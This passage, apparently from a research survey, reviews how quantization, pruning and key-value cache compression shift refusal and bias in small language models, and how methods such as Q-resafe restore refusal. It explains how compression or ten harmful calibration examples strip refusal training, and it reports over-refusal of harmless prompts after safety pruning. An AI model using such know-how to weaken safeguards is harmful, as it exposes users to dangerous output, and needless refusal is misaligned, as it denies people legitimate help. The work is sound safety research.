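| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit shifts is statistically significant. Kaya attributes them to the many forced-start replies that are close to the boundary between complying and refusing. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. A changed label therefore proves little by itself. The 4-bit Llama build changed the label on 104 of 562 prompts, with 52 changes in each direction.

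Greedy decoding also makes the models more consistent than they are in normal use. With sampling at a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the same 16-bit Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, while a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. Switching to the 4-bit build therefore changed individual outcomes only slightly more than rerunning the 16-bit model did. Kaya's main results all come from greedy decoding, so the shifts could be larger or smaller in an app that samples.

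Slightly larger models also give inconsistent responses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at several temperatures. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, did not get the same label every time. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of labels changed, partly because the judge was inconsistent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model Larsen examined most closely, the instability was concentrated in requests where the right answer is debatable. Labels were unstable for 89% of the requests for copyrighted text, but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

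Models that only pick from a fixed list are steadier. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two such models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 2,400 questions. Restarting the server, switching software or changing how many requests ran together altered at most 0.92% of the answers. Rounding to 8 bits altered 0.9% to 2.1%, and rounding to 4 bits altered 3.5% to 5.8%. Kaya probably saw so many changed labels at 8 bits because a free-text reply of a hundred tokens can diverge at far more points than a single choice can.

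### Two shifts in opposite directions

Llama-3.2-3B became less compliant at 4 bits. On 400 jailbreak prompts in the free start, the original complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). The two differed on 67 prompts, with only the original complying on 54 and only the 4-bit build on 13. If rounding had no net effect, those 67 should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. The 8-bit build showed no significant drop.

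Kaya also tried 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The 4-bit build refused 15.2% of them, against 9.5% for the original. It refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before. The build therefore seems to react more strongly to the style of a jailbreak without recognising harm any better. The comparison on jailbreak-style requests is weaker evidence than the main result, because Kaya had not planned it in advance and it rests on only 22 changed labels.

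Qwen2.5-3B shifted in the opposite direction in the forced start. Its 4-bit build continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%, a rise of 6.2 points (interval 2.8 to 9.8) by the judge's labels. It showed no significant shift in the free start.

The judge probably missed some of the harm. Kaya checked it by labelling 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which build had written which. For Qwen2.5-3B, these labels give a shift of 19.4 points, three times the judge's estimate, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the disagreement concerns replies cut off at the study's 128-token limit. Many of these opened with something like a refusal and had only just begun to help. Kaya counted them as harmful, while the judge tended to mark a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself.

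The interval for this model is wide because Kaya labelled only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge rated both replies harmless. Each of those 25 pairs stands for almost 16 prompts and can move the estimate by 2.8 points. Kaya also labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge rated the two replies differently, but these account for just 4.4 of the 19.4 points, so the estimate depends mostly on a few sampled pairs. The direction of the change is much more certain. Among the 101 pairs, Kaya found that the 4-bit model's reply alone was harmful in 34 and the original model's alone in 9. Scoring with Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, also showed a rise, of 11.0 points. Kaya was the only annotator, though, and nobody hand-labelled the free-start replies.

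Qwen3-4B did not shift significantly in either setting. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the rise was only 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Llama's drop also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3. Effects that stand out in a first test often shrink in a second, so the worst builds in a large audit may look less bad when retested on new prompts.

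### Errors of the same size in a different pattern

Reduced ability to predict text doesn't explain the two shifts. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, reduced this ability in all three models more than any other working build did, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour unchanged. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least ability of the three under the default 4-bit format but had the largest free-start shift.

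Kaya then made artificial errors to separate the size of the rounding error from its pattern. For a table of original weights W, the rounding error is

E = rounded weights − W

In the earlier example, a weight of 0.10 became 0.08, so its error is −0.02. Kaya added altered versions of the errors, E, to the 16-bit weights, W. The mirror image, W − E, moves every weight by the same distance in the opposite direction. A shuffled version rearranges the 64 errors in each group among the weights in that group. A Gaussian version replaces the errors with random numbers from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of the table has the same total error (the square root of the sum of squares) as before. The last copies add half or twice the real error, giving W + ½E and W + 2E.

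| Copy | A weight of 0.10 becomes | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | 0.08 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error in a 16-bit copy, W + E | 0.08 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image, W − E | 0.12 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error, W + ½E | 0.09 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error, W + 2E | 0.06 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled errors, three draws | 0.10 plus another weight's error | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
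| Gaussian errors, three draws | 0.10 plus random noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The W + E copy reproduced both shifts without any 4-bit software, so the shifts come from the weights and not from the program that unpacks them. They depend on more than the size of the error. If size alone mattered, the mirror image and the random versions would have pushed each model the same way as the real error. The mirror image pushed both models the other way, and the six random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. Scaling the real error up or down scaled the shift roughly in proportion.

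The half-error copy of Llama predicted text about as well as the original, so a developer checking perplexity would probably see nothing wrong. But its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 points lower.

The evidence that the effect depends on a specific pattern of errors is strong for Qwen but less clear for Llama. Two of the three shuffled errors moved Llama more than half as much as the real error did. Shuffling keeps each group's set of errors and changes only which weights get them, so something about the groups may matter as well as the exact pattern. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift does not reverse when the error is reversed. Neither mirror-image result is significant alone, although each differs clearly from its real build's result.

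Six draws are too few to tell whether rounding is worse than random noise. Llama's random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build is less than two standard deviations from their mean, so an unlucky random pattern could plausibly cause as large a shift. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only in the two cases where a shift had already appeared, which favours real errors that look unusual. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows how a single draw can mislead. A model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 35.1% on a test after 4-bit rounding, and 38.6% and 33.4% after two draws of matched noise, so rounding looks harmful compared with the first draw and helpful compared with the second.

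The experiment supports a modest explanation of why audits disagree. A perturbation of this size can raise or lower refusal, depending on its pattern. Every quantization method leaves a different pattern of errors, so two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave differently.

### Other formats and the refusal direction

Kaya's tests of other formats support this. An AWQ build of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 4.8 points, nearly as much as the default build. An AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B did not shift significantly, unlike the one in Kadadekar's audit, which used different prompts and software. GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points, but it produced such a poor build of Qwen that Kaya excluded it.

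Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly. It changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. The format takes 5 bits per weight, half a bit more than the default, but the extra size doesn't explain why it did better on Qwen, because an mlx-lm build with groups of 32 also takes 5 bits and shifted Qwen by 4.1 points.

Kaya tested only builds made by rounding a finished model, not the kind that phone makers ship when they use quantization-aware training. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests, but many phones don't have enough free memory.

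Kaya also checked whether movement along the refusal direction could identify bad builds without a behavioural test, but the measurement was not reliable enough for a developer to choose a build by it. In the forced start, the 4-bit Qwen build moved the model's activations away from refusal, as one would expect, but one of the Gaussian copies and the MXFP4 build moved them nearly as far without complying significantly more often. In the free start, the 4-bit build moved them even further, yet its behaviour did not shift. Llama's activations moved slightly towards refusal, but the copy with twice the error, which refused the most, moved them away from refusal.

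### Which decisions flip

Kaya's controls concern the overall rate of refusal. Other researchers have tried to predict which individual decisions will change, and most start from the margin, the gap between the score of the option a model prefers and the score of the next best. The simplest account treats rounding as random noise added to this margin. If the noise has a typical size σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability

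P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. A decision whose margin equals σ flips 16% of the time, and one with twice that margin only 2% of the time.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score replies so that a system can choose between them. At least 89% of the flipped decisions had a margin of less than 2σ. The share of all decisions in that range dropped from 24.9% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% in one with 8 billion, which may explain why small models suffer most from compression. Compressing a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits changed 119 of 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.

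The formula predicts where flips occur better than how many occur. It overestimated the flip rate for all these reward models, but underestimated it for Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model that Shewale and colleagues used as a judge. The predicted rate for that model was 23.6%, and the actual rate was 37.6%.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed a different account in August 2026. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, they found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion, and that a fitted line predicts flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1 point. The line has the form

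m′ ≈ c·m + b

where m′ is the margin after compression and c is usually below 1. Shrinking alone can't flip anything, because multiplying a positive margin by a positive c leaves it positive. The offset b or leftover noise has to push it past zero, and a shrunken margin makes this easier. With c = 0.9 and b = −0.3, for example, every decision with an original margin below about 0.33 would flip. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) fitted the same kind of line to a small model that makes single decisions and found a downward shift with growing noise instead of shrinkage. The exact form may therefore depend on the model, but flips again occurred at small margins.

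Razan and Shivam (2026) ran the closest test for refusals, which Kaya describes. They compared the actual error from 4-bit quantization with random weight noise, and measured the model's margin on the first token of its reply. Random noise predicted too few flips, and the refusals that failed were those that had been weakest in the original model. Hua and colleagues saw the same pattern in their bias tests.

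*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, reports that compressed models mostly repeated mistakes the originals already made occasionally, and that only 0.18% of failures were new. If the same is true of refusals, a tester could send each harmful prompt to the original model several times, note which ones it refuses only some of the time, and try those first on the compressed model.

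A tester can know which decisions are fragile without knowing which way they will go or how much the changes will matter. Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. When compression and random noise moved the output probabilities equally far, most compression methods changed about as many next-token choices as the noise did, and they raised margins about as often as they lowered them. This is compatible with Kaya's result, because Felicio counted changes of every kind while Kaya measured the balance between complying and refusing. Similar numbers of changes can also have very different effects. Two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B changed nearly the same share of its choices on school mathematics problems, but one lowered its accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it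 by 4.8.

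## Pruned weights and compressed caches

Pruning removes some weights altogether, usually by setting them to zero, whereas rounding keeps every weight in some form. The developer has to decide which weights the model can do without, and the common methods for deciding take no account of safety.

### How software chooses the weights

Magnitude pruning, the classic method, scores each weight by its size and removes the smallest. But a small weight can matter a good deal if the number it multiplies is usually large. Wanda, a method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), therefore includes the input in the score:

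magnitude score = |W_ij|

Wanda score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the strength of that input across sample text (the square root of the sum of its squared values). A weight of 0.5 whose input has strength 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.1 whose input has strength 20 scores 2. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight first, while Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output, and it needs no retraining.

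Which weights are pruned depends on the sample text used to score them. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used 128 passages from a general collection of web pages, which rarely contain a dangerous request followed by a refusal. An input that becomes strong only in that situation looks weak in the sample, so the weights attached to it get low scores and are among the first removed. Rath and Maliakkal offer this as a likely explanation of their results but did not test it directly.

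The explanation is more plausible if refusal depends on few weights, and it sometimes does. Earlier studies found that removing a small number of neurons can badly weaken refusal. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to spread refusal more widely by gradually removing those neurons during fine-tuning, while preference training rebuilt refusal in the rest of the model. The new models withstood deliberate pruning much better, and the success rate of some attacks fell by up to 90%.

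### Refusals lost and gained

Li and colleagues removed the smallest 10% and then 20% of the weights from six chat models and sent each version 100 harmful prompts. They counted how many prompts changed outcome and how many of those changed from refusals to answers. The rest must have changed from answers to refusals, and the table shows both kinds of change.

| Model | Refusals lost at 10% | Gained at 10% | Lost at 20% | Gained at 20% |
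|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Gemma-2-2B lost at most 2% and did best at both levels, although it is the second-smallest model. Llama-3.2-1B did worst. Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically weakens safeguards, especially in models below 4 billion parameters, but these counts give that claim little support. At 10%, no model refused fewer prompts in total than before. At 20%, the six models together lost 44 refusals and gained 40.

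Much of this looks like the churn that Kaya found in close decisions. The detector probably added to the churn, because it counted any reply containing a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal.

This kind of pruning also saves no space or time on most devices. Rath and Maliakkal found that Mistral-7B took up 14.5 GB both before and after pruning set 70% of its weights to zero, because the file stores a zero like any other number. Each answer still took about 0.27 seconds on Apple hardware, which multiplies by the zeros too. Some Nvidia chips can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, but most phone chips can't.

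To save memory, a developer has to remove whole neurons, attention heads or layers. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) found that removing layers from several families of small models caused large and consistent damage to refusal. The intact models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, while the pruned ones refused 29% to 51%. This evidence is also firmer, because one author labelled 240 replies by hand and agreed with the automatic detector on 92% of them.

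Developers usually retrain a model briefly after removing layers, and the choice of training text strongly affects what the model refuses. The intact Qwen model in this study refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on a mixture that included safety examples brought back both behaviors, with as little as a million tokens. A mixture without safety examples produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A developer who tested only harmless prompts would think this retraining had improved the model.

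A pruning method can also protect the parts of a model that matter for refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that after 30% pruning with such a method, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 21.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 35.3% for a baseline method.

### Stereotyped answers after pruning

Rath and Maliakkal mainly studied bias. They asked the same 12,148 unanswerable questions as in their quantization study, again five times each. The table gives the share of stereotyped answers before and after pruning with Wanda.

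| Model | Original | 50% removed | Rise in perplexity at 50% | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 46.5% | 33.2% |

For Mistral-7B at 50%, perplexity hardly changed, but the share of stereotyped answers rose by 84%. Of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer from the original model, 41% now did. Mistral chose a stereotyped answer more than half the time, whereas guessing among the three options would produce one a third of the time.

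The other two models barely changed at 50%, although their perplexity rose much more. At 70%, Gemma chose all three options about equally often, which suggests it was close to guessing and had not learned to prefer the stereotype.

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that more sophisticated pruning is more dangerous, because it keeps a model fluent while removing its caution. This fits the results for Mistral well, but not those for Phi. With half its weights removed by magnitude, Phi gave stereotyped answers about a third of the time, while Wanda, the more sophisticated method, left the rate slightly below that of the unpruned model.

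### Removing weights linked to harmful replies

Pruning can also make a model refuse more. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, adapted Wanda to look for weights that contribute to harmful output. They collected safe and unsafe replies from the model itself, measured the inputs only while it was writing its reply, and divided one score by the other:

importance = (|W| × input strength in unsafe replies) / (|W| × input strength in safe replies)

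The weight's size cancels out of the score, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high score therefore means that the weight's input is much more active when the model writes something unsafe. The software removes 10% of the weights in the highest-scoring component, recalculates the scores and repeats until 3% of the model's weights are gone. A slower version compares several possible sequences of removals and keeps the best.

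The slower version produced these results on Mistral-7B:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | 22.8% | 1.17% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts that look suspicious | 22.7% | 46.0% |
| Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 | 8.07 | 7.13 |

Unsafe replies nearly disappeared, but the model now refused almost half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The fall in unsafe replies may also be somewhat overstated. Si and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it contained no stock refusal phrase, and their list of phrases included "illegal" and "unethical", so a harmful answer with a disclaimer could be counted as safe. The model did become harder to jailbreak by four known methods. The success rate of the most effective method fell from 54.0% to 21.8%.

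The side effects varied between models. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 42.5% to 65.0% in Gemma-7B but fell from 43.0% to 24.3% in a version of Llama-3-8B whose safety training had been damaged by later fine-tuning. The method also cut unsafe replies from 20.7% to 3.8% in an 8-bit build of Mistral-7B.

The pruned model needs no extra memory or time on a phone. Pruning Mistral-7B takes 8 to 41 minutes and 18 GB of graphics memory, so a developer would do it before shipping the model.

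These results are consistent with the losses from ordinary pruning, because the two procedures remove different weights. Ordinary pruning removes weights that contribute little to general text, amounting to a tenth to a half of the model or more, and these can include the weights behind refusal. Si and colleagues removed 3%, choosing weights that were more active in unsafe replies than in safe ones. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) supports this distinction by separating weights that help produce harmful text from weights that suppress it.

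### When the cache outgrows the model

Even after a developer has compressed the weights, a long conversation can fill a phone's memory through the key-value cache. Phi-3.5-mini has 32 layers, and for each token every layer stores a key and a value of 3,072 numbers each. At 16 bits, one token takes

2 × 32 × 3,072 × 2 bytes = 393 kilobytes

which is more than three times as much as in Llama-3.2-3B. A conversation of 8,192 tokens therefore needs 3.2 GB, while the model's weights need only 2.1 GB at 4.5 bits each. Together they come close to the 6 GB that an iPhone app can use. Storing the cache at 4 bits would shrink it to about 0.8 GB.

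Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested how rounding the cache affects refusal in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used 1,894 prompts and eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache. A guard model decided whether each reply was a refusal, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

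Their best-known result is that Mistral-7B, with a 4-bit cache, answered 15.2% (50 of 328) of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But the model was hardly more likely to help with harmful requests overall. Its refusal rate on all 520 requests fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, so about 44 requests must have changed from answered to refused.

Net losses were much larger in some of the other models. The table covers the seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and gives each one's perplexity as a multiple of the original model's.

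| Model | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache | 4-bit cache | Perplexity | 3-bit cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.19× | 55.8% | 4.9× |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 1.03× | 63.5% | 1.35× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 10.0% | 6,900× | 19.4% | 10,700× |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 91.9% | 1.09× | 47.7% | 9.1× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 1.12× | 96.3% | 4.8× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 1.02× | 98.3% | 1.5× |
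| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 88.5% | 1.03× | 74.6% | 1.26× |

In this table, perplexity rose by at least 26% whenever the refusal rate fell by more than 5 points, although Xu and colleagues say that refusal can collapse without a noticeable rise in perplexity. Qwen2.5-7B was so badly damaged that any quality check would catch it. Perplexity is still a poor guide to how far refusal falls. At 3 bits, it rose nearly fivefold in both Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, but Phi's refusal rate fell by 41 points while Llama's rose by 3.

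The number of bits doesn't determine how many refusals a model loses either. With an 8-bit cache of whole numbers, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals. In vLLM, a program for serving models from data centres, the same model lost 7.1% and 30.3% with two 8-bit floating-point formats on a set of 100 requests. These formats use several of their bits to represent a wide range of sizes, which leaves fewer for precision.

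### One scale for all channels

Xu and colleagues trace the losses to how the software sets the rounding scale. Each position in a key or value vector is a channel, and a few outlier channels have much larger values than the rest. If all channels share a scale, the outliers make the rounding step too coarse for the others, just as an extreme weight does for its group.

Suppose one channel runs from −12 to 12, and another, which helps to separate requests the model should refuse from those it should answer, runs from −0.6 to 0.6. At 4 bits, the formula from the first section gives these results:

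| | Step | 0.5 becomes | −0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared scale | 24 / 15 = 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Own scale for the small channel | 1.2 / 15 = 0.08 | 0.48 | −0.48 |

The small channel stores zero for every request when it shares a scale, which loses information that a separate scale would almost entirely preserve. This loss may hardly change perplexity, because perplexity depends on all the channels together and this one contributes little to ordinary text.

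Separate scales help less when the channels that matter for refusal are themselves outliers, since the shared scale already suits them. They can also fail when many layers contribute to refusal and small errors build up from one to the next. To tell these cases apart, Xu and colleagues round one layer at a time, find the layer where this removes most refusals, and compare the two kinds of scale there:

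reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale)

The result was 100% for Gemma-2-9B and 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. A high value suggests giving each group of 64 channels its own scale, while a lower one suggests keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor and involves no retraining.

In the best cases, the repair recovered about 97% of the lost refusals. Keeping the first two of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers at 16 bits cut its refusal losses at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%. Group scales cut Gemma-2-9B's losses at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%, but recovered only 52% of Mistral-7B's. The diagnosis is more useful for choosing a repair than for predicting how well it will work. DeepSeek-7B scored 87.5%, but KIVI, an existing method that gives every key channel its own scale, recovered only 22% of its losses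 at 2 bits.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion paper by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, attributes the differences between models to the training that follows the main run rather than to their architecture. If this is right, a developer would have to repeat the diagnosis after each new round of refusal training.

### What the repair costs on a phone

Of the eleven models, only Phi-3.5-mini is below the rough limit of 4 billion parameters for flagship phones. Six models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their weights need about 4 to 5 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, which suits a laptop. The other four have 24 to 72 billion parameters and need 13 GB or more.

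The recommended repair makes little sense for Phi. It keeps 15 of the 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3 bits. Xu and colleagues put the extra memory at 47%, but that is the share of layers kept at 16 bits, each of which takes more than five times the space of a 3-bit layer. The repaired cache averages 9.1 bits per number, about three times the size of the 3-bit cache. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller and safer. It lost 0.6% of Phi's refusals, compared with 6.9% after the repair. For Qwen2.5-7B, correcting the memory figure in the same way raises it from 7% to about 21%, but the repair is still worthwhile.

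A phone developer who needs a smaller cache than 8 bits allows could use KIVI at 4 bits, which cut Phi's losses from 4.8% to 2.4%. But Xu and colleagues kept the weights at 16 bits, whereas a phone would normally round both the weights and the cache. Their results don't show how the two kinds of error combine.

Another way to shrink the cache is to drop some of its tokens. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that this can make a model ignore some of its instructions while still following others. Safety rules that an app places at the start of every conversation are among the instructions at risk, because they stay in the cache throughout and are a natural target for compression.

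*AnchorKV* (2026) changes the rule for choosing which tokens to keep in the compressed cache, using a stored direction associated with harmful requests. The developer can adjust the strength of this protection, but at a very high setting, attacks succeeded 78% of the time, more often than against the compressed cache with no protection.

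## Restoring refusal during or after quantization

A developer who finds that a 4-bit build refuses too few harmful requests can try another format. Several teams have instead tried to repair such builds, or to quantize a model in a way that keeps its refusals. The most detailed attempt is Q-resafe (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025), a method that briefly retrains a quantized model to reply as the original does.

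### How Q-resafe works

The software sends a set of prompts to both the original model and the quantized model. For each prompt, it marks the original's reply as preferred and the quantized model's reply as rejected, so nobody has to rate the replies. If the original is unavailable, another well-aligned model can supply the preferred replies.

Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. For one prompt, the loss to be minimised is

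loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)) ] )

P is the probability that the model under repair assigns to a reply, and P₀ is the probability that the unrepaired build assigns to it. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. Before training, P equals P₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 (with β set to 1).

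Q-resafe changes only the weights that seem to matter most. It scores each weight with a formula called SNIP:

score = |weight × gradient|

The gradient is the rate at which the model's error in predicting a reply changes as the weight changes. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives a score that estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. By default, training updates the 60% of weights with the highest scores and recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues call these weights safety-critical, but when the prompts are harmless chats, it isn't obvious how the score could distinguish weights needed for refusal from weights needed for ordinary answers.

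The software stores the changes as the product of two narrow tables of numbers, A and B, and rounds that product to the build's own low-precision format before adding it:

repaired weights = quantized weights + round(mask × (A × B))

The mask is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the rest, so the repaired model stays quantized. The 4-bit Llama-2-7B takes 3.5 GB after repair, compared with 12.6 GB for the original and 2.8 GB for the smallest 4-bit builds in the comparison.

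### Attack success before and after

Chen and colleagues compared Q-resafe with three methods that train on sample text as part of quantization. AQLM rounds the weights and then fine-tunes them, LLM-QAT is a form of quantization-aware training, and QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model. The table gives attack success on harmful requests when the sample text was harmless chat. The last two columns give the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, as a measure of ordinary usefulness.

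| Build | Attack success, original | Three other methods | Q-resafe | Usefulness, original | Usefulness, Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 4-bit | 0.3% | 16.9% to 42.5% | 1.8% | 71.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 8-bit | 0.3% | 15.1% to 41.7% | 1.6% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-7B, 4-bit | 9.2% | 20.7% to 39.1% | 10.1% | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| Gemma-7B, 8-bit | 9.2% | 18.4% to 37.1% | 9.8% | 66.5% | 66.4% |

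Q-resafe brought both models' attack success rates within 2 points of the originals' with little loss of usefulness. It worked less well at lower precision, where attack success on Llama was 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits.

Repairing either the QLoRA or the LLM-QAT build with Q-resafe took 1.2 hours of GPU time on data-centre hardware. On the QLoRA build, Q-resafe reached an attack success rate of 2.4%, and ordinary DPO took 3.8 hours to reach the same rate. On the LLM-QAT build, Q-resafe reached 1.6%, while DPO reached 1.5% in 9.6 hours.

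Training only selected weights saves time, but it doesn't seem to protect quality, which was the main argument for it. When Chen and colleagues trained every weight, attack success was 1.6% and the model scored 7.3 out of 10 on a conversation test. Training the default 60% of weights took 0.9 hours less and gave 1.8% and 7.1. Training only 20% saved another 0.7 hours, but attack success was 13.9%.

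Chen and colleagues tested plain AWQ under varied sampling settings because it does no training. The 4-bit Llama build reached 42.4%, which the paper compares with the original model's 0.3% under ordinary settings. But the original reached 25.1% under the same sampling setting as the 4-bit build, so compression added about 17 points. Other audits found much less damage from AWQ on models of this size.

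Chen and colleagues also did the repair differently here. They skipped the preference training, kept the critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4, which reduced attack success to 25.0%. If they used the default setting, which keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits, the model averages about 11 bits per weight and isn't really a 4-bit build.

### What ten bad examples can do

Calibration data is the sample text that software uses while quantizing a model. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds: harmless chats, ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and ten examples that contain nothing harmful but teach the model to obey without question. The table shows attack success for 4-bit Llama-2-7B. The first row is the unquantized 16-bit model after fine-tuning on the same examples.

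| Method | Harmless chats | Ten obedience examples | Ten harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, 16-bit | no figure | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.5% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Q-resafe | 1.8% | 13.6% | 13.5% |

Ten examples were enough to undo most of the model's refusal training. Using 8 bits instead of 4 hardly helped, since the three other methods still reached 65% to 83% with the harmful examples. Anyone who quantizes a model with a dataset from the internet should therefore check what the dataset contains.

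Most of this damage comes from training on bad examples rather than from rounding. Fine-tuning alone took the 16-bit model from 0.3% to 50.0%, and with 100 harmful examples it reached 80.3%, almost as high as AQLM's 81.9%. The warning applies to methods that train on their calibration data. These results don't show that the same text would do as much harm in a method that only uses it to measure activations. The harmless column has no 16-bit control, so its results can't separate the effect of rounding from that of fine-tuning on chats.

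Q-resafe has an advantage in the last column because it replaces the dataset's answers with new ones generated by the original model, so most of the harmful requests are paired with refusals. The other methods trained on the harmful answers. Replacing the answers is a sensible precaution, but it makes the comparison uneven.

### A contrastive loss during quantization

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, try to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. They build on methods that transform a model before rounding. The software multiplies a layer's weights W by a matrix T and its inputs X by the inverse of T:

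WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

Without rounding, the two changes cancel out. With rounding, a well-chosen T spreads out extreme values so that the errors are smaller. Most methods choose T to keep the layer's output, or the model's predictions, close to the original's. Wee and colleagues choose it by minimising

loss = KL(chat model ‖ quantized model) − α × KL(base model ‖ quantized model)

KL measures how much two sets of token probabilities differ, and is zero when they match. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, which has had refusal training. The subtracted term pushes it away from the base model, which has not. Of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the first term covers only the 500 that the chat model rates most likely, and the subtracted term covers only the 500 on which the chat and base models disagree most. These limits prevent the subtracted term from ruining the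 model's predictions. With α at 1, perplexity was 8.4 with the limits and 69,031 when both terms covered the whole vocabulary.

The tests used 4 bits for both weights and activations, which is harsher than rounding weights alone. The score is accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

| Model | Original | Best other method | Alignment-aware |
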